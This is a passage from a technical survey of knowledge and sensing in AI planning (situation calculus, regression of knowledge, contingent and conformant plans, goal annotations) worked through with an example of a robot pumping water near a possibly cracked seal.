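4. If it moves one unit away instead, the true distance is 7, which is still close. But the distance could have been 9 before and could be 10 now, so the robot no longer knows.

In the last case, the fact remains true but the agent no longer knows it. The same happens to the pump robot when it pumps with a sound seal.

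A situation that sensing has eliminated can't become accessible again. Rajaratnam and colleagues relax this by adding a forgetting action. They keep all the possible situations in one relation, regardless of sensing, and get K from it by blocking the situations that disagree with a sensing result. *forget(checkFloor)* removes the blocks that *checkFloor* added, so the robot still remembers that it checked, but not what it found. One motive for this work is that vendors should not retain their customers' credit card details, which is a sensible use of a goal of ignorance. But forgetting also lets the pump robot achieve the goal ¬KLeak by seeing the water and then forgetting what it saw.

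### What the axiom takes for granted

The second formula compares f(s′) with f(s), the true value of the fluent. It cannot represent a sensor reading that differs from the true value, so noisy sensors need a different model.

The check must also not change the fluent it senses. Rajaratnam and colleagues warn that an action that both senses and changes a fluent may not yield knowledge of the fluent's new value. For example, suppose a pressure test reports whether the seal is cracked but can crack a brittle seal. If the test reports "sound" and the robot doesn't know whether the seal is brittle, the robot knows only that the seal was sound before the test.

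The axiom requires the agent to know about every action that occurs. Kelly and Pearce (2015), in *Asynchronous Knowledge with Hidden Actions in the Situation Calculus*, call this requirement unreasonable in many settings with several agents. Suppose the robot checks the floor in the evening and finds it dry, but a colleague may run the pump overnight. If the robot applies the axiom only to its own actions, it will still conclude in the morning that the floor is dry.

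Kelly and Pearce instead define knowledge by what the agent has observed. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that matches its observations, however many hidden actions that situation contains. To reason about this, they calculate a *persistence condition*, which must be true now for φ to stay true through every sequence of hidden actions. If the only hidden actions are pump runs, the persistence condition for a dry floor is that the floor is dry and the seal is sound. A robot that found the floor dry therefore knows in the morning that it is still dry if it also found the seal sound, but not if it checked only the floor.

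There is also the assumption that agents know exactly what their actions do, which Thielscher's fluent calculus removes.

### Regression: from later knowledge to the initial situation

A planner needs to find out whether a sequence of actions will give the robot the knowledge its goal requires. One way is *regression*, which rewrites a question about the situation after some actions as an equivalent question about the initial situation. It works backwards from the last action to the first.

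For ordinary fluents, the successor state axioms supply the rewriting. With [a]φ again meaning "φ holds after action a", the axiom for Leak gives:

[pump]Leak ≡ Cracked ∨ Leak

The rule for knowledge appears in Claßen and Lakemeyer (2006), in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Programs using ES*. ES is a version of the situation calculus that does without explicit names for situations. With Knows for their knowledge operator, the rule is:

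[a]Knows(φ) ≡ (SF(a) ∧ Knows(SF(a) ⊃ [a]φ)) ∨ (¬SF(a) ∧ Knows(¬SF(a) ⊃ [a]φ))

Each half covers one possible answer. If the action returns yes, only the situations in which it would return yes remain possible, and φ must be true after the action in all of them. This is the same as knowing beforehand that φ will be true if the answer is yes. The other half does the same for the answer no.

For an ordinary action, SF(a) is always true. The second half disappears and the rule becomes:

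[a]Knows(φ) ≡ Knows([a]φ)

The robot knows φ after the action if and only if it knew beforehand that the action would result in φ. The "if" direction is the perfect recall axiom of Yu and colleagues.

Now take an action that senses a condition ψ, and let φ be a statement about the world alone. Sensing doesn't change the world, so [a]φ is just φ:

[sense ψ]Knows(φ) ≡ (ψ ∧ Knows(ψ ⊃ φ)) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ Knows(¬ψ ⊃ φ))

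These two rules are enough to settle when the pump robot reaches K¬Leak.

#### After *pump* alone

1. The question is whether [pump]Knows(¬Leak) is true at the start.
2. *pump* is an ordinary action, so this is equivalent to Knows([pump]¬Leak).
3. The axiom for Leak gives [pump]¬Leak ≡ ¬(Cracked ∨ Leak), which is the same as ¬Cracked ∧ ¬Leak. The question becomes Knows(¬Cracked ∧ ¬Leak).
4. A conjunction is true in every accessible situation exactly when both its parts are. This gives Knows(¬Cracked) ∧ Knows(¬Leak).
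5. The robot knows at the start that the floor is dry, so the second part is true. What remains is Knows(¬Cracked).

The robot must therefore know at the start that the seal is sound. It doesn't know this, so pumping alone never produces K¬Leak. Step 3 also gives the condition on the seal that the designer had to add by hand in the language 𝒦.

#### After *pump* and then *checkFloor*

1. The question is whether [pump][checkFloor]Knows(¬Leak) is true at the start. Regression takes *checkFloor* first.
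2. Putting Leak for ψ and ¬Leak for φ in the sensing rule turns [checkFloor]Knows(¬Leak) into (Leak ∧ Knows(Leak ⊃ ¬Leak)) ∨ (¬Leak ∧ Knows(¬Leak ⊃ ¬Leak)).
3. The formula Leak ⊃ ¬Leak is equivalent to ¬Leak. The first half therefore requires that there be a leak and that the robot know there is none. Whatever the robot knows is true, so this is impossible and the first half drops out.
4. The formula ¬Leak ⊃ ¬Leak is a tautology, which the robot knows automatically. The second half reduces to ¬Leak.
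5. The whole question is now [pump]¬Leak.
6. By the axiom for Leak, this is ¬Cracked ∧ ¬Leak.
7. The floor is dry at the start, so what remains is ¬Cracked.

The result no longer contains Knows. The robot ends up knowing that there is no leak if and only if the seal is sound, whether or not it knew this beforehand.

A planner still can't rely on the sequence to achieve K¬Leak, because the robot would have to know beforehand that the remaining condition, ¬Cracked, is true, and Knows(¬Cracked) is false at the start. The sequence is guaranteed to achieve only the weaker goal KwLeak. By the same steps, Knows(Leak) after *pump* and *checkFloor* reduces to Cracked, so KwLeak reduces to Cracked ∨ ¬Cracked, which is always true.

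The table adds two more sequences.

| Actions | K¬Leak at the end reduces to | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| pump | the robot knows at the start that the seal is sound | no |
| pump, checkFloor | the seal is sound at the start | no |
| checkSeal, pump | the seal is sound at the start | no |
| replaceSeal, pump | nothing: it is always true | yes |

Checking the seal beforehand and checking the floor afterwards lead to the same condition. But a robot that checks the seal first can replace it before any water escapes, if its plan is allowed to branch. In the last row, *replaceSeal* makes Cracked false in every accessible situation, so the robot has the knowledge that *pump* requires.

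Claßen and Lakemeyer prove that questions about what the agent knows after actions always reduce to ordinary first-order reasoning about the initial situation. A program therefore doesn't have to list the accessible situations one by one, which helps because n facts of unknown value can combine in up to 2ⁿ ways. *Reasoning about Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends the regression of knowledge to actions whose outcomes are not fixed in advance.

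Levesque and Lakemeyer note that if a robot has been running for years, regression may have to work back through millions of actions to answer a question about the present. The alternative is *progression*, which updates the robot's description of the world after each action, much as a planner updates a belief state. The robot can do this while it is otherwise idle, but it loses the record of what was true earlier. Progression also isn't always possible, because first-order logic cannot always express the updated description.

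### Sensing one thing to learn another

The sensing rule does not require ψ and φ to concern the same fluent. This is useful when the agent can't observe X directly. Putting ¬X for φ gives:

[sense ψ]Knows(¬X) ≡ (ψ ∧ Knows(ψ ⊃ ¬X)) ∨ (¬ψ ∧ Knows(¬ψ ⊃ ¬X))

Suppose the robot knows that X always produces some sign ψ, written Knows(X ⊃ ψ). This is equivalent to Knows(¬ψ ⊃ ¬X), so if the robot looks for the sign and learns that it is absent, it also knows that X is false.

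Finding the sign is much less helpful. To learn from it that X is false, the robot must know ψ ⊃ ¬X. But if it also knows X ⊃ ψ, it can infer that X is false before looking, so seeing the sign never gives it that knowledge. Seeing the sign also doesn't establish that X is true, unless the robot knows that nothing else produces the sign.

Suppose a panel hides the floor under the pump, but any leak flows into a drain that the robot can see. If the drain is dry, the robot knows there was no leak (K¬Leak). If it is wet, the robot can't tell, because rainwater also enters the drain. To know that X was avoided, an agent needs a sign that X always produces. The sign can have other causes, but they only mean that the robot sometimes can't confirm success when there was no leak.

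Forth and Shanahan, in *Indirect and Conditional Sensing in the Event Calculus*, study this kind of inference in the event calculus, a logic that describes which events happen at which times and what they start or stop. Their example is a device with two inputs and one output. The output is active exactly when both inputs are. The agent can sense the inputs but not the output, and its goal is to know whether the output is active. Their plan is:

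1. Sense the first input.
2. If it is active, sense the second input.

If the first input is inactive, the output must be inactive too, and the agent can stop. If the first is active, the output has the same value as the second, so the agent senses that too. Either way, it learns the state of the output. Always sensing both inputs would also work, but Forth and Shanahan argue that a real agent should sense only what it needs to.

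The inputs here cause the output, whereas water in the drain is an effect of the leak. The inference is the same in both cases because it requires only that X implies the sensed condition. *checkSeal* followed by *pump* also works this way.

Elimination is another form of indirect sensing. In an example from Claßen and Lakemeyer, a robot knows that a box is in one of two rooms, and it looks in the first. If the box isn't there, the robot knows that it is in the second without looking there. The robot can work out in advance that looking in the first room will tell it where the box is. Claßen and Lakemeyer let a program test for this, so that the robot looks only if it doesn't know the box's location and knows that looking will reveal it.

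An indirect conclusion depends on the sensor and on the link between what is sensed and what is inferred. If the drain's inlet is blocked, the drain can stay dry while water spreads across the floor. The robot will then correctly observe that the drain is dry but wrongly infer that there is no leak.

Forth and Shanahan also allow an agent to perform an action with conditional effects only if it knows whether the conditions hold. This restriction on the action would prevent the robot from pumping until it knew whether the seal was cracked, even if its goal was only ¬KLeak.

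### Robots that do not know what their actions do

In Scherl and Levesque's theory, the same axioms determine what an action does and what the agent expects it to do. Thielscher's *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot* uses separate axioms for each. It works in the fluent calculus, which has terms for states of the world as well as for situations. The formula KState(s, z) means that in situation s the robot considers the state z possible. Each action has *state update axioms*, which describe its actual effects, and a *knowledge update axiom*, which describes how it changes the set of states the robot considers possible. When the robot knows the action's effects accurately, the knowledge update axiom mirrors the state update axioms.

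An example with two robots shows why the distinction matters. Each robot stands in front of a door with a button that opens the door if it is closed and closes it if it is open.

Blindie knows what the button does but can't sense the door and doesn't know whether it is open. Pressing the button turns each possible state into the opposite one, so there is still one state with an open door and one with a closed door. Thielscher proves by induction that this remains true however many times Blindie presses the button, so Blindie can never know that the door is open, even when it is.

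Dumbie knows that the door is closed and that the button is related to the door, but not how. Its knowledge update axiom allows each press either to change the door's state or to leave it as it was. A single press would in fact open the door, but after any number of presses Dumbie still considers it possible that the door is closed. Thielscher's proof assumes that pressing buttons is the only action available.

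Scherl and Levesque's axiom can describe Blindie but can't directly describe Dumbie. A designer can sometimes work around this by representing the uncertain effect as an uncertain fact. In the pump example, that fact is Cracked. The robot doesn't know whether pumping will wet the floor because it doesn't know whether the seal is cracked.

Thielscher's version of the persistence result has to account for the separation. An agent keeps its knowledge of an unaffected fluent if it knows the action's effects accurately and knows that the action is possible. The second condition is necessary because an agent can learn something from performing an action successfully. For example, a robot that walks through a doorway can conclude that the door was open.

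Thielscher's robots can be ignorant of an action's effects but not mistaken about them, because one of his axioms requires the actual state to be among those the robot considers possible. A knowledge update axiom under which pumping never wets the floor would contradict this requirement if the pump robot pumped with a cracked seal. The floor would be wet, but it would be dry in every state the robot considered possible.

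ES does allow false beliefs. Claßen and Lakemeyer mention an earlier formulation with two theories of action, one true of the world and one that the agent believes. The mistaken pump robot fits into this framework, with Knows now meaning belief. After pumping with a cracked seal, it believes that there is no leak. If it then checks the floor, the sensing rule gives a strange result. The half of the rule that applies when there is water is

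Leak ∧ Knows(Leak ⊃ ¬Leak)

The derivation above discarded this half because knowledge is always true. Here there is a leak, but the robot believes ¬Leak and so also believes Leak ⊃ ¬Leak. The formula is therefore true, and the robot formally satisfies K¬Leak just after seeing the water. This happens because the observation has eliminated every situation the robot considered possible, and any statement is true in every member of an empty set. By the same definition, the robot also believes that there is a leak.

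A controller that tests only for K¬Leak would report success at this point. It should also test whether any situations remain accessible and treat an empty set as evidence that its theory is wrong. For the robot to recover, it needs a theory of belief change. Levesque and Lakemeyer point to versions of the situation calculus that add one using a preference relation over situations.

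## Plans that must end with the agent knowing

Of the four fixed sequences considered for the pump, only *replaceSeal* followed by *pump* guarantees K¬Leak. The two that include a check do not, because a robot following a fixed sequence cannot respond to what it finds. A contingent plan lets it respond by branching on the result.

Programs could generate contingent plans before there was a clear account of what made such a plan correct. In *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, Levesque (1996) proposed such an account, defining a plan as a program that the robot knows at the outset will lead to a final situation where the goal is satisfied.

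### What makes a branching plan correct

Belle (2018), in *On Plans With Loops and Noise*, restates this condition for plans that take the form of small machines. Each internal state of the machine names an action, and what the robot senses determines the next internal state. For a goal φ, the theory of the domain and the description of the plan must together entail:

∀s. K(s, S₀) ⊃ ∃s′. Run(start, s, end, s′) ∧ φ(s′)

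Run(start, s, end, s′) means that if the machine begins in its start state in situation s, it reaches its end state in situation s′. The plan must therefore finish with φ true when started in any situation that the robot initially considers possible. For a knowledge goal, φ is a formula such as K¬Leak. The definition assumes exact sensors and actions with predictable effects.

Belle's machines can branch only on what the robot senses, but a richer language lets a programmer write tests that the agent can't evaluate. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) imagine an agent facing two doors, with a treasure behind one and a monster behind the other. The plan "if the treasure is behind door 1, go through door 1; otherwise go through door 2" provably reaches the treasure, but an agent that doesn't know where the treasure is can't follow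 it. Similarly, the plan "if the seal is cracked, replace it; then pump" keeps the floor dry in both worlds, but without checking the seal, the robot doesn't know whether to start with *replaceSeal* or *pump*. The proof that a strong plan for ¬X also achieves K¬X doesn't cover this plan, because it allows branching only on sensing results.

To exclude such plans, Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000), in *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, use an *action selection function* σ, which assigns an action to every situation. They then define what it means for an agent in situation s to be able to reach φ by following σ:

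CanGet(φ, σ, s) ≝ ∃s′. OnPath(σ, s, s′) ∧ Knows(φ, s′) ∧ ∀t. (s ≤ t < s′ ⊃ ∃a. Knows(σ(now) = a, t))

OnPath(σ, s, s′) means that the actions σ prescribes lead from s to s′. For CanGet to be true, the agent must know φ at s′ and must know, at each step on the way, which action comes next. The agent can achieve φ if there is some σ for which it knows, before it starts, that CanGet is true.

Their main example is an agent that wants to fell a tree but doesn't know how many chops it will take. If the agent can look after each chop, it can achieve the goal by chopping until it sees that the tree is down. If it can't look, it can't achieve the goal by this definition, because it would never know that it had chopped enough times, even though some number of chops would bring the tree down.

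The number of chops has no upper limit, so one natural way of testing plans fails. In *On Ability to Autonomously Execute Agent Programs with Sensing*, Sardiña, De Giacomo and colleagues consider a test that follows up every sensing result consistent with the results so far. "Still standing" is consistent after any number of chops, so the test includes a case where the tree never falls, although the theory implies that every tree eventually does. They instead fix one possible world at a time and take all the sensing results from it. They also prove that only problems solvable by a plan without loops pass the first test. The pump is such a problem, so its plans can be finite trees.

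*A Complete Epistemic Planner without the Epistemic Closed World Assumption*, by Wan, Yang and colleagues, defines a solution as a tree of actions. An ordinary action has one continuation and a sensing action has two, one for each possible result. A tree solves the problem if the agent's knowledge satisfies each action's precondition when the agent reaches that action, and satisfies the goal at the end of every branch.

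### When looking may reveal X

Suppose the robot has no mop and no spare seal. As regression showed, *pump* followed by *checkFloor* guarantees KwLeak but not K¬Leak. If the robot finds water, it can do nothing more.

Suppose the agent considers some state w possible in which X is true and none of its actions can make X false. Then no plan guarantees K¬X, even with a better sensor. If w is the actual state, X is still true at the end of any plan. The agent can only know what is true, so it doesn't know ¬X.

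Sensing alone can therefore guarantee K¬X only if the agent already knows ¬X. Sensing actions don't change the world, so if X is true in any possible state, the argument about w applies. A single sensing action that reports whether X is true can guarantee KwX. To help guarantee K¬X, sensing has to guide a choice between other actions. For instance, if the robot had a mop, it could pump, check the floor and mop if it was wet.

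The robot without a mop or a spare seal has no guaranteed plan for "Pumped and K¬Leak", even though it starts with a dry floor. In the cracked world, pumping causes a leak that the robot can't remove. A planner that requires a guarantee will therefore report that there is no plan. It won't return *pump*, *checkFloor* as a second best, so the robot will neither pump nor look. If the user wants it to do either, they have to change the goal.

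### Three ways to change the goal

In the table, *report* is an additional action that makes a new fluent, Reported, true.

| New goal | Plan | If the seal is sound | If the seal is cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumped ∧ KwLeak | pump, checkFloor | pumped; known to be dry | pumped; known to be wet |
| Pumped ∧ (K¬Leak ∨ (KLeak ∧ Reported)) | pump, checkFloor; if wet, report | pumped; known to be dry | pumped; known to be wet; reported |
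| K¬Leak ∧ (Pumped ∨ KCracked) | checkSeal; if sound, pump | pumped; known to be dry | not pumped; known to be dry |

The goal KwLeak gives the robot a reason to check for a leak but no reason to avoid one. The robot could check the seal, find it cracked and pump anyway, and it would still satisfy the goal because it would know that there was a leak. An agent may even achieve KwX by making X true. If the robot were able to crack the seal, it could do so, pump, and know that the floor was wet without checking anything. A designer who wants information about X should therefore set the goal of knowing whether X was true at a particular time, before the agent could change it.

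The second goal prescribes a response to a leak. It needs the condition KLeak because, if the designer wrote "Pumped ∧ (K¬Leak ∨ Reported)", the robot could pump and send a report without looking at the floor. Even with KLeak, a reported leak satisfies the goal as fully as a dry floor does, so the robot may pump with a seal that it knows is cracked. To rule this out, the designer has to specify a preference for the dry floor.

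Only the third goal prevents the leak, but it may leave the pumping undone. The condition that allows the robot not to pump has to be KCracked, meaning that the robot knows the seal is cracked. If the condition were ¬K¬Cracked, meaning that the robot doesn't know the seal is sound, the robot could satisfy the goal by doing nothing, because at the start it doesn't know the seal is sound and does know that the floor is dry.

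Checking the seal beforehand protects only against the causes of leaks that the model includes. Checking the floor afterwards would also reveal water from the dripping pipe that the designer forgot. But a planner doesn't need to add that check to the third plan, because in its model the robot already knows that the floor is dry. A designer who doubts the model must therefore require the final check, for instance by adding to the goal that the robot has checked the floor since pumping.

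### Checking before a dangerous step

The designer can also attach the requirement to the action instead of the goal. If *pump* has the *knowledge precondition* K¬Cracked, a plan can include it only if the robot will know by then that the seal is not cracked, whatever the goal is. This is stricter than Forth and Shanahan's rule, which would let the robot pump when it knows the seal is cracked.

Some knowledge preconditions are unrelated to danger. In *On sensing and off-line interpreting in GOLOG*, Lakemeyer describes a traveller who can't go to her departure gate without knowing which gate it is. She reads the gate number on a monitor and then buys a newspaper. If the number is 90 or higher, she goes to the gate and buys coffee there; otherwise, she buys coffee before going to the gate. Lakemeyer's system lets a plan branch on a condition at any point where the agent knows whether it is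 true, so her plan can branch after she buys the newspaper instead of immediately after she reads the monitor.

GOLOG is a robot programming language based on the situation calculus. The programmer writes an outline, and an interpreter fills in the details. In *How to Execute a Conditional?*, Scherl, Lespérance and colleagues extend the interpreter so that the programmer can leave out the sensing actions. When the interpreter reaches an instruction of the form "if C then …", it first makes a small plan to achieve KwC.

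Their example is making a three-egg omelette from eggs that may be bad. The agent can tell whether an egg is bad only once it is in a bowl. The program is a loop in which the agent breaks an egg into the small bowl, throws it out if it is bad, and otherwise pours it into the large bowl. Before the test for a bad egg, the interpreter inserts either an inspection, which may need good light, or a sniff, which may not work if the agent has a cold. The loop also tests whether the large bowl contains three eggs, but the agent can work this out from what it has done, so the interpreter inserts no sensing action there.

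The small bowl lets the agent check each egg before adding it to the others. Suppose exactly three of five eggs are good. An agent that uses the small bowl throws out only the bad ones. If it breaks eggs straight into the large bowl and inspects them there, it may have to throw out a good egg along with a bad one, leaving too few good eggs for the omelette.

An agent may also have to change something before it can sense. Scherl and colleagues require that the agent can still work out whether C was true when it reached the test. They contrast this with an earlier approach that was stricter about what the agent could change. Suppose the agent has to find out whether a file contains the word "theorem", and it knows that a second file contains the word if and only if the first one does. Under their definition, it may delete the first file and search the second, because it still learns whether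 the first file contained the word.

### Acting first and verifying afterwards

Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, argues that planners should not always have to check before acting. The paper describes PUCCINI, a planner for a software agent that used Unix commands and the internet to carry out people's requests. Suppose the goal is to find out whether the combination of a safe is 31-24-15. The obvious method is to dial it, but the planner can't use this method if the agent must already know that a number is right before dialling it. Printing raises a similar problem, because the command that sends a document to the printer gives no information about the print job. The agent has to look at the print queue afterwards to find out whether the job exists.

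PUCCINI can therefore assume a condition, act on it and verify it later. It records this as a *verification link*, which specifies the action, the assumed condition and the later observation that will confirm it. For the pump, the robot could assume that the seal is sound, pump, and then perform *checkSeal*. If the seal is sound after pumping, it was sound during pumping too, so there was no leak.

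As Golden explains, the confirmation must be an observation. Replacing the seal after pumping would make the seal sound, but it wouldn't show whether the old seal was sound while the pump was running. The agent also must not change the condition between the action and the observation. If the robot pumps, replaces the seal and then checks it, it learns only about the new seal. Until an observation confirms the assumption, PUCCINI treats any effect that depends on the assumption as unknown. It doesn't record the floor as dry, and it won't perform another action that requires a dry floor.

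In PUCCINI's language, the goal *satisfy(P)* requires the agent to know P at the end, so a success the agent hasn't confirmed doesn't count. (A separate annotation, *initially*, requires the agent to find out whether P was true when it received the goal, which it can't do by changing P.) PUCCINI doesn't need a guarantee that a plan will work, so it can adopt *pump*, *checkSeal* as a plan for K¬Leak even though the plan may fail. It alternates between planning and acting so that it can look for another way to reach the goal if the check shows that the plan's assumption was false.

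Golden tested three versions of the planner on ten typical requests. The full version solved all ten. A version that let actions verify their own assumptions, but not those of earlier actions, solved eight. A version with no verification solved two, though Golden notes that this comparison is not entirely fair because the action descriptions relied on verification.

Golden also gives an example in which trying first is a mistake. Dialling every possible combination on a safe would reveal the right one, but the first wrong number might set off an alarm. The robot with no mop has the same problem, since any damage will already be done if it checks the floor after pumping. This is why Huang and colleagues' lunar controller acts on an assumption only if it can undo the action.

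A check can also come too late. If the robot pumps, mops and then checks the floor, it will find the floor dry whether or not the pump leaked. It will know that there is no water there now, but not whether there was any before it mopped.

### Programs that branch on knowledge

Another way to make sure that the agent can always follow its plan is to test only what it knows. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Succinct Policies for Partially Observable Domains*, study *knowledge-based programs*, in which the conditions for branches and loops are statements about the agent's knowledge. They show that such programs can express the same plans as ordinary conditional plans, often much more compactly. For the pump, a program might be:

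```
checkSeal
if K(not Cracked) then pump
```

The robot can always evaluate K¬Cracked, even without *checkSeal*. If it doesn't know whether the seal is cracked, the condition is simply false, and it doesn't pump. But the position of the negation matters. Suppose the programmer wrote:

```
if not K(Cracked) then pump
```

The robot can evaluate this condition too, and at the start it is true. The robot therefore pumps without knowing anything about the seal.

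Minesweeper is an example of the safe form. The program of Zanuttini and colleagues clicks on a square only if the player knows that there is no mine under it, and repeats this until the player knows that the board is clear. Each click reveals the number of mines in the neighbouring squares, which may show that other squares are safe. Depending on the initial hints, the player may run out of squares they know to be safe before they know that the board is clear. The program then never hits a mine but never finishes either, so it is not a strong plan, because a strong plan must always end with the goal achieved.

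Their other example is a machine with three components that the agent can test and replace. The goal is for all three to work. One suitable program is:

```
while some component is not known to work:
    choose the first such component
    if its condition is unknown, test it
    if it is known to be broken, replace it
```

Suppose the agent knows that component 1 works exactly when components 2 and 3 both work, and that component 1 or component 2 is broken. Component 1 must be broken, because if it worked, component 2 would too. The agent replaces component 1 without testing it, then tests component 2. If component 2 works, component 3 must be broken, so the agent replaces component 3 without testing it. If component 2 is broken, the agent replaces it, tests component 3, and replaces component 3 if it is broken.

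Zanuttini and colleagues describe this behaviour, but the loop printed in their manuscript continues only while there is a component whose state is unknown. Taken literally, it would never replace component 1, because the agent knows from the start that component 1 is broken. If X means "this component is broken", the printed loop achieves KwX for every component, but the goal requires K¬X.

### When the planner is unsure what the agent knows

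All the plans so far start from a single belief state, so the planner knows exactly what the agent does and doesn't know. This depends on the *epistemic closed-world assumption*, which says that if the agent cannot prove that it knows φ, then it doesn't know φ. Wan and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, planning for a single agent's knowledge reduces to contingent planning.

Wan and colleagues give three cases in which the assumption is inappropriate. The agent may be unable to work out everything it doesn't know. It may want a general plan for use in many situations. Or it may be trying to recognise what another agent intends without being sure what that agent knows.

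Their example of a general plan is a variation on the puzzle of the wolf, the sheep and the cabbages. Every Monday, a farmer has to take at least two of the three across a river. On the day, he will know of two that are there, but the planner doesn't know which two, so it can't prove for any one of the three that he knows it is there. The epistemic closed-world assumption would then imply that he doesn't know of any of them, which contradicts what the planner was told. The ordinary closed-world assumption fails in the same way when the record states that at least one of two seals is cracked.

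Wan and colleagues' planner, EPK, drops the assumption and looks for a plan that works for every belief state consistent with the description. Under the plan, the farmer first asks whether the boat can carry two items. If it can, he tries to take the sheep and the cabbages across, brings the cabbages back, and then tries to take the wolf and the cabbages across. Trying to take something that isn't there has no effect, so the same plan works every Monday. If the boat can carry only one item, he takes them one at a time, without leaving anything alone with something that would eat it.

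This also helps when the agent has information that the planner lacks. Suppose the robot inspected the seal last night, but the planner has no record of the result. The planner can describe this as "KCracked or K¬Cracked". If the goal is KwCracked, EPK returns an empty plan, because the robot already knows whether the seal is cracked. A planner limited to a single belief state would have to include both the sound and cracked worlds in it, so it would send the robot to check the seal again.

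Dropping the epistemic closed-world assumption also changes which plans achieve the goal ¬KLeak. Suppose the planner knows only that the robot knows the floor is dry. With the assumption, the robot doesn't know whether the seal is cracked, so *pump* is enough. Without it, the robot may already know that the seal is cracked, in which case it would know that pumping had caused a leak. EPK would therefore have to reject *pump* and find a plan such as *replaceSeal* followed by *pump*.

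## Knowing without looking, and knowing that X never happened

A robot that replaces the seal and then pumps ends up knowing that the floor is dry without using a sensor. So an agent can sometimes achieve the goal K¬X without looking. It can *prevent* X, as this robot does, or *force* X to be false whatever happened before, as in *pump* followed by *mop*.

Forcing works because mopping makes Leak false in every accessible situation, by the axiom for Leak. The robot therefore needs no information about the seal.

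Smith and Weld (1998) note in *Conformant Graphplan* that it can be hard to tell whether a work surface is clean or an instrument is sterile, but easy to clean the surface or sterilise the instrument. Similarly, Golden and colleagues point out that a software agent that deletes every file in a directory knows exactly what the directory contains, even if it knew nothing about the contents before. Actions can also destroy knowledge. In the same system, compressing a file makes its length unknown, so an agent that knew the length of every file in the directory no longer does.

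### The bomb in the toilet

Forcing and preventing are both forms of conformant planning. A conformant plan may succeed for different reasons in different initial states. Smith and Weld imagine a patient who has one of several diseases, but nobody can determine which. A conformant plan for this patient is a course of drugs that together cover all the diseases without interacting harmfully, even if no single drug cures them all.

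The standard example is the bomb in the toilet, which appeared earlier as a program in the language 𝒦. Smith and Weld's version has two packages, P1 and P2, and the goal is ¬Armed. The table traces the plan of dunking both packages.

| | Bomb in P1 | Bomb in P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | armed | armed |
| After Dunk(P1) | disarmed | armed |
| After Dunk(P2) | disarmed | disarmed |

After the first dunking, the agent may have disarmed the bomb, but it doesn't know whether it has. After the second, the bomb is disarmed in both columns, so K¬Armed is true. The agent knows this without knowing which package held the bomb.

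Smith and Weld's planner, CGP, builds a separate planning graph for each possible world. It chooses Dunk(P1) to disarm the bomb in the first world and Dunk(P2) to disarm it in the second. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it can't perform an action in only one of them, and CGP must check what each action does in the other world. Neither action has any effect there, so CGP keeps the plan.

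The check matters in a second version, where dunking a package clogs the toilet and the agent can't dunk anything in a clogged toilet. Dunk(P1) is necessary in the first world, but in the second it clogs the toilet before the agent can dunk P2. Dunking P2 first causes the same problem in the first world, so no fixed sequence works in both. (Eiter and colleagues' agent could flush between dunkings, which makes a conformant plan possible again.) If the agent has a detector that shows whether P1 contains the bomb, it can use that first and then dunk the right package.

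### When the agent has to look

These examples suggest an exact condition. Suppose the goal is about the world, such as "Pumped and ¬Leak". For each world w the agent considers possible, let Plans(w) be the set of fixed action sequences that would achieve the goal from w. The same condition covers "Pumped and K¬Leak", because a plan guaranteed to achieve either goal is guaranteed to achieve the other.

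If a sequence belongs to Plans(w) for every w, it is a conformant plan and the agent doesn't have to look. Two examples are *replaceSeal* then *pump*, and *pump* then *mop*. If Plans(w) is empty for some w, as with the robot that has no mop and no spare seal, no plan can guarantee the goal, with or without sensing.

Sensing is unavoidable in the remaining case, where each world has an action sequence that works but no single sequence works in all of them. Any guaranteed plan must then branch, and the agent needs a sensing result to choose a branch. The clogging toilet and Son and Baral's security door are both examples. Sensing helps only if it distinguishes the worlds that need different actions before the agent takes a step that makes the goal unreachable in one of them.

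If no action can change a fact, an agent that doesn't know it at the start can learn it only by sensing it or something connected with it, because ordinary actions that don't affect a fact leave the agent ignorant of it. No action can change a fact about the past. When the robot dries the floor, it doesn't change whether the floor was wet an hour ago.

### A dry floor after a leak

In this case, forcing can defeat the purpose of the goal. Suppose the seal is cracked and the robot follows the plan *pump*, *mop*. Water spreads over the floor, the robot wipes it up, and K¬Leak is then true. The plan is correct because the goal concerns only the end of the plan, when there is no leak.

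Whether this is acceptable depends on why the user wanted to avoid a leak. Mopping is a perfectly good solution if the concern was that someone might slip on the way out, but it can't undo the damage if the leak reached an electrical cable on the floor. The plan also gives the user no way to find out whether there was a leak, because the robot mops in both worlds and the floor looks the same afterwards. A robot designed to hide its leaks would do much the same thing, but this one mops only because that is the shortest plan without a spare seal.

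### Saying when a condition matters

Designers of software agents met this problem early, because many requests to such agents refer to more than one moment. They solved it by annotating each goal. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced the language UWL, and *Representing Sensing Actions* (Golden and Weld, 1996) followed it with SADL, the Sensory Action Description Language, which the planner PUCCINI uses. Both languages label each effect of an action as either a change to the world (*cause*) or an observation of it (*observe*). The table explains four annotations on goals. *find-out* comes from UWL, *initially* comes from SADL, and *satisfy* appears in the operators of planners built on either language.

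| Annotation | What the agent must do | Example with files | Example with the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfy(P) | make P true by any means, and know at the end that it is true | make a directory readable before listing it | leave the floor dry, by mopping if necessary |
| find-out(P) | learn the value of P | learn the directory's pathname | learn whether the seal is cracked |
| initially(P) | know at the end whether P was true when the request arrived | identify the file that was called paper.tex | learn whether the floor was wet before the robot started |
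| hands-off(P) | leave P unchanged throughout | leave a file's permissions alone | leave the floor as it is |

The first two file examples come from the description of the Unix command *ls* that Golden and colleagues gave their planner. To list a directory, the agent may have to move to it or change its protection, so the description labels those conditions *satisfy*. It labels the pathname *find-out* because the agent needs to know where the directory is and has no reason to rename it.

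Golden illustrates *initially* with the request to find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it kr.tex. The annotations specify that the file has the first name at the start and the second at the end, so the agent must identify the file before renaming it. Without them, the request would be contradictory because the file would need both names at once. The same two annotations can express a request to leave things as the agent found them. The agent must find out the initial value of P, change P if necessary, and then restore it.

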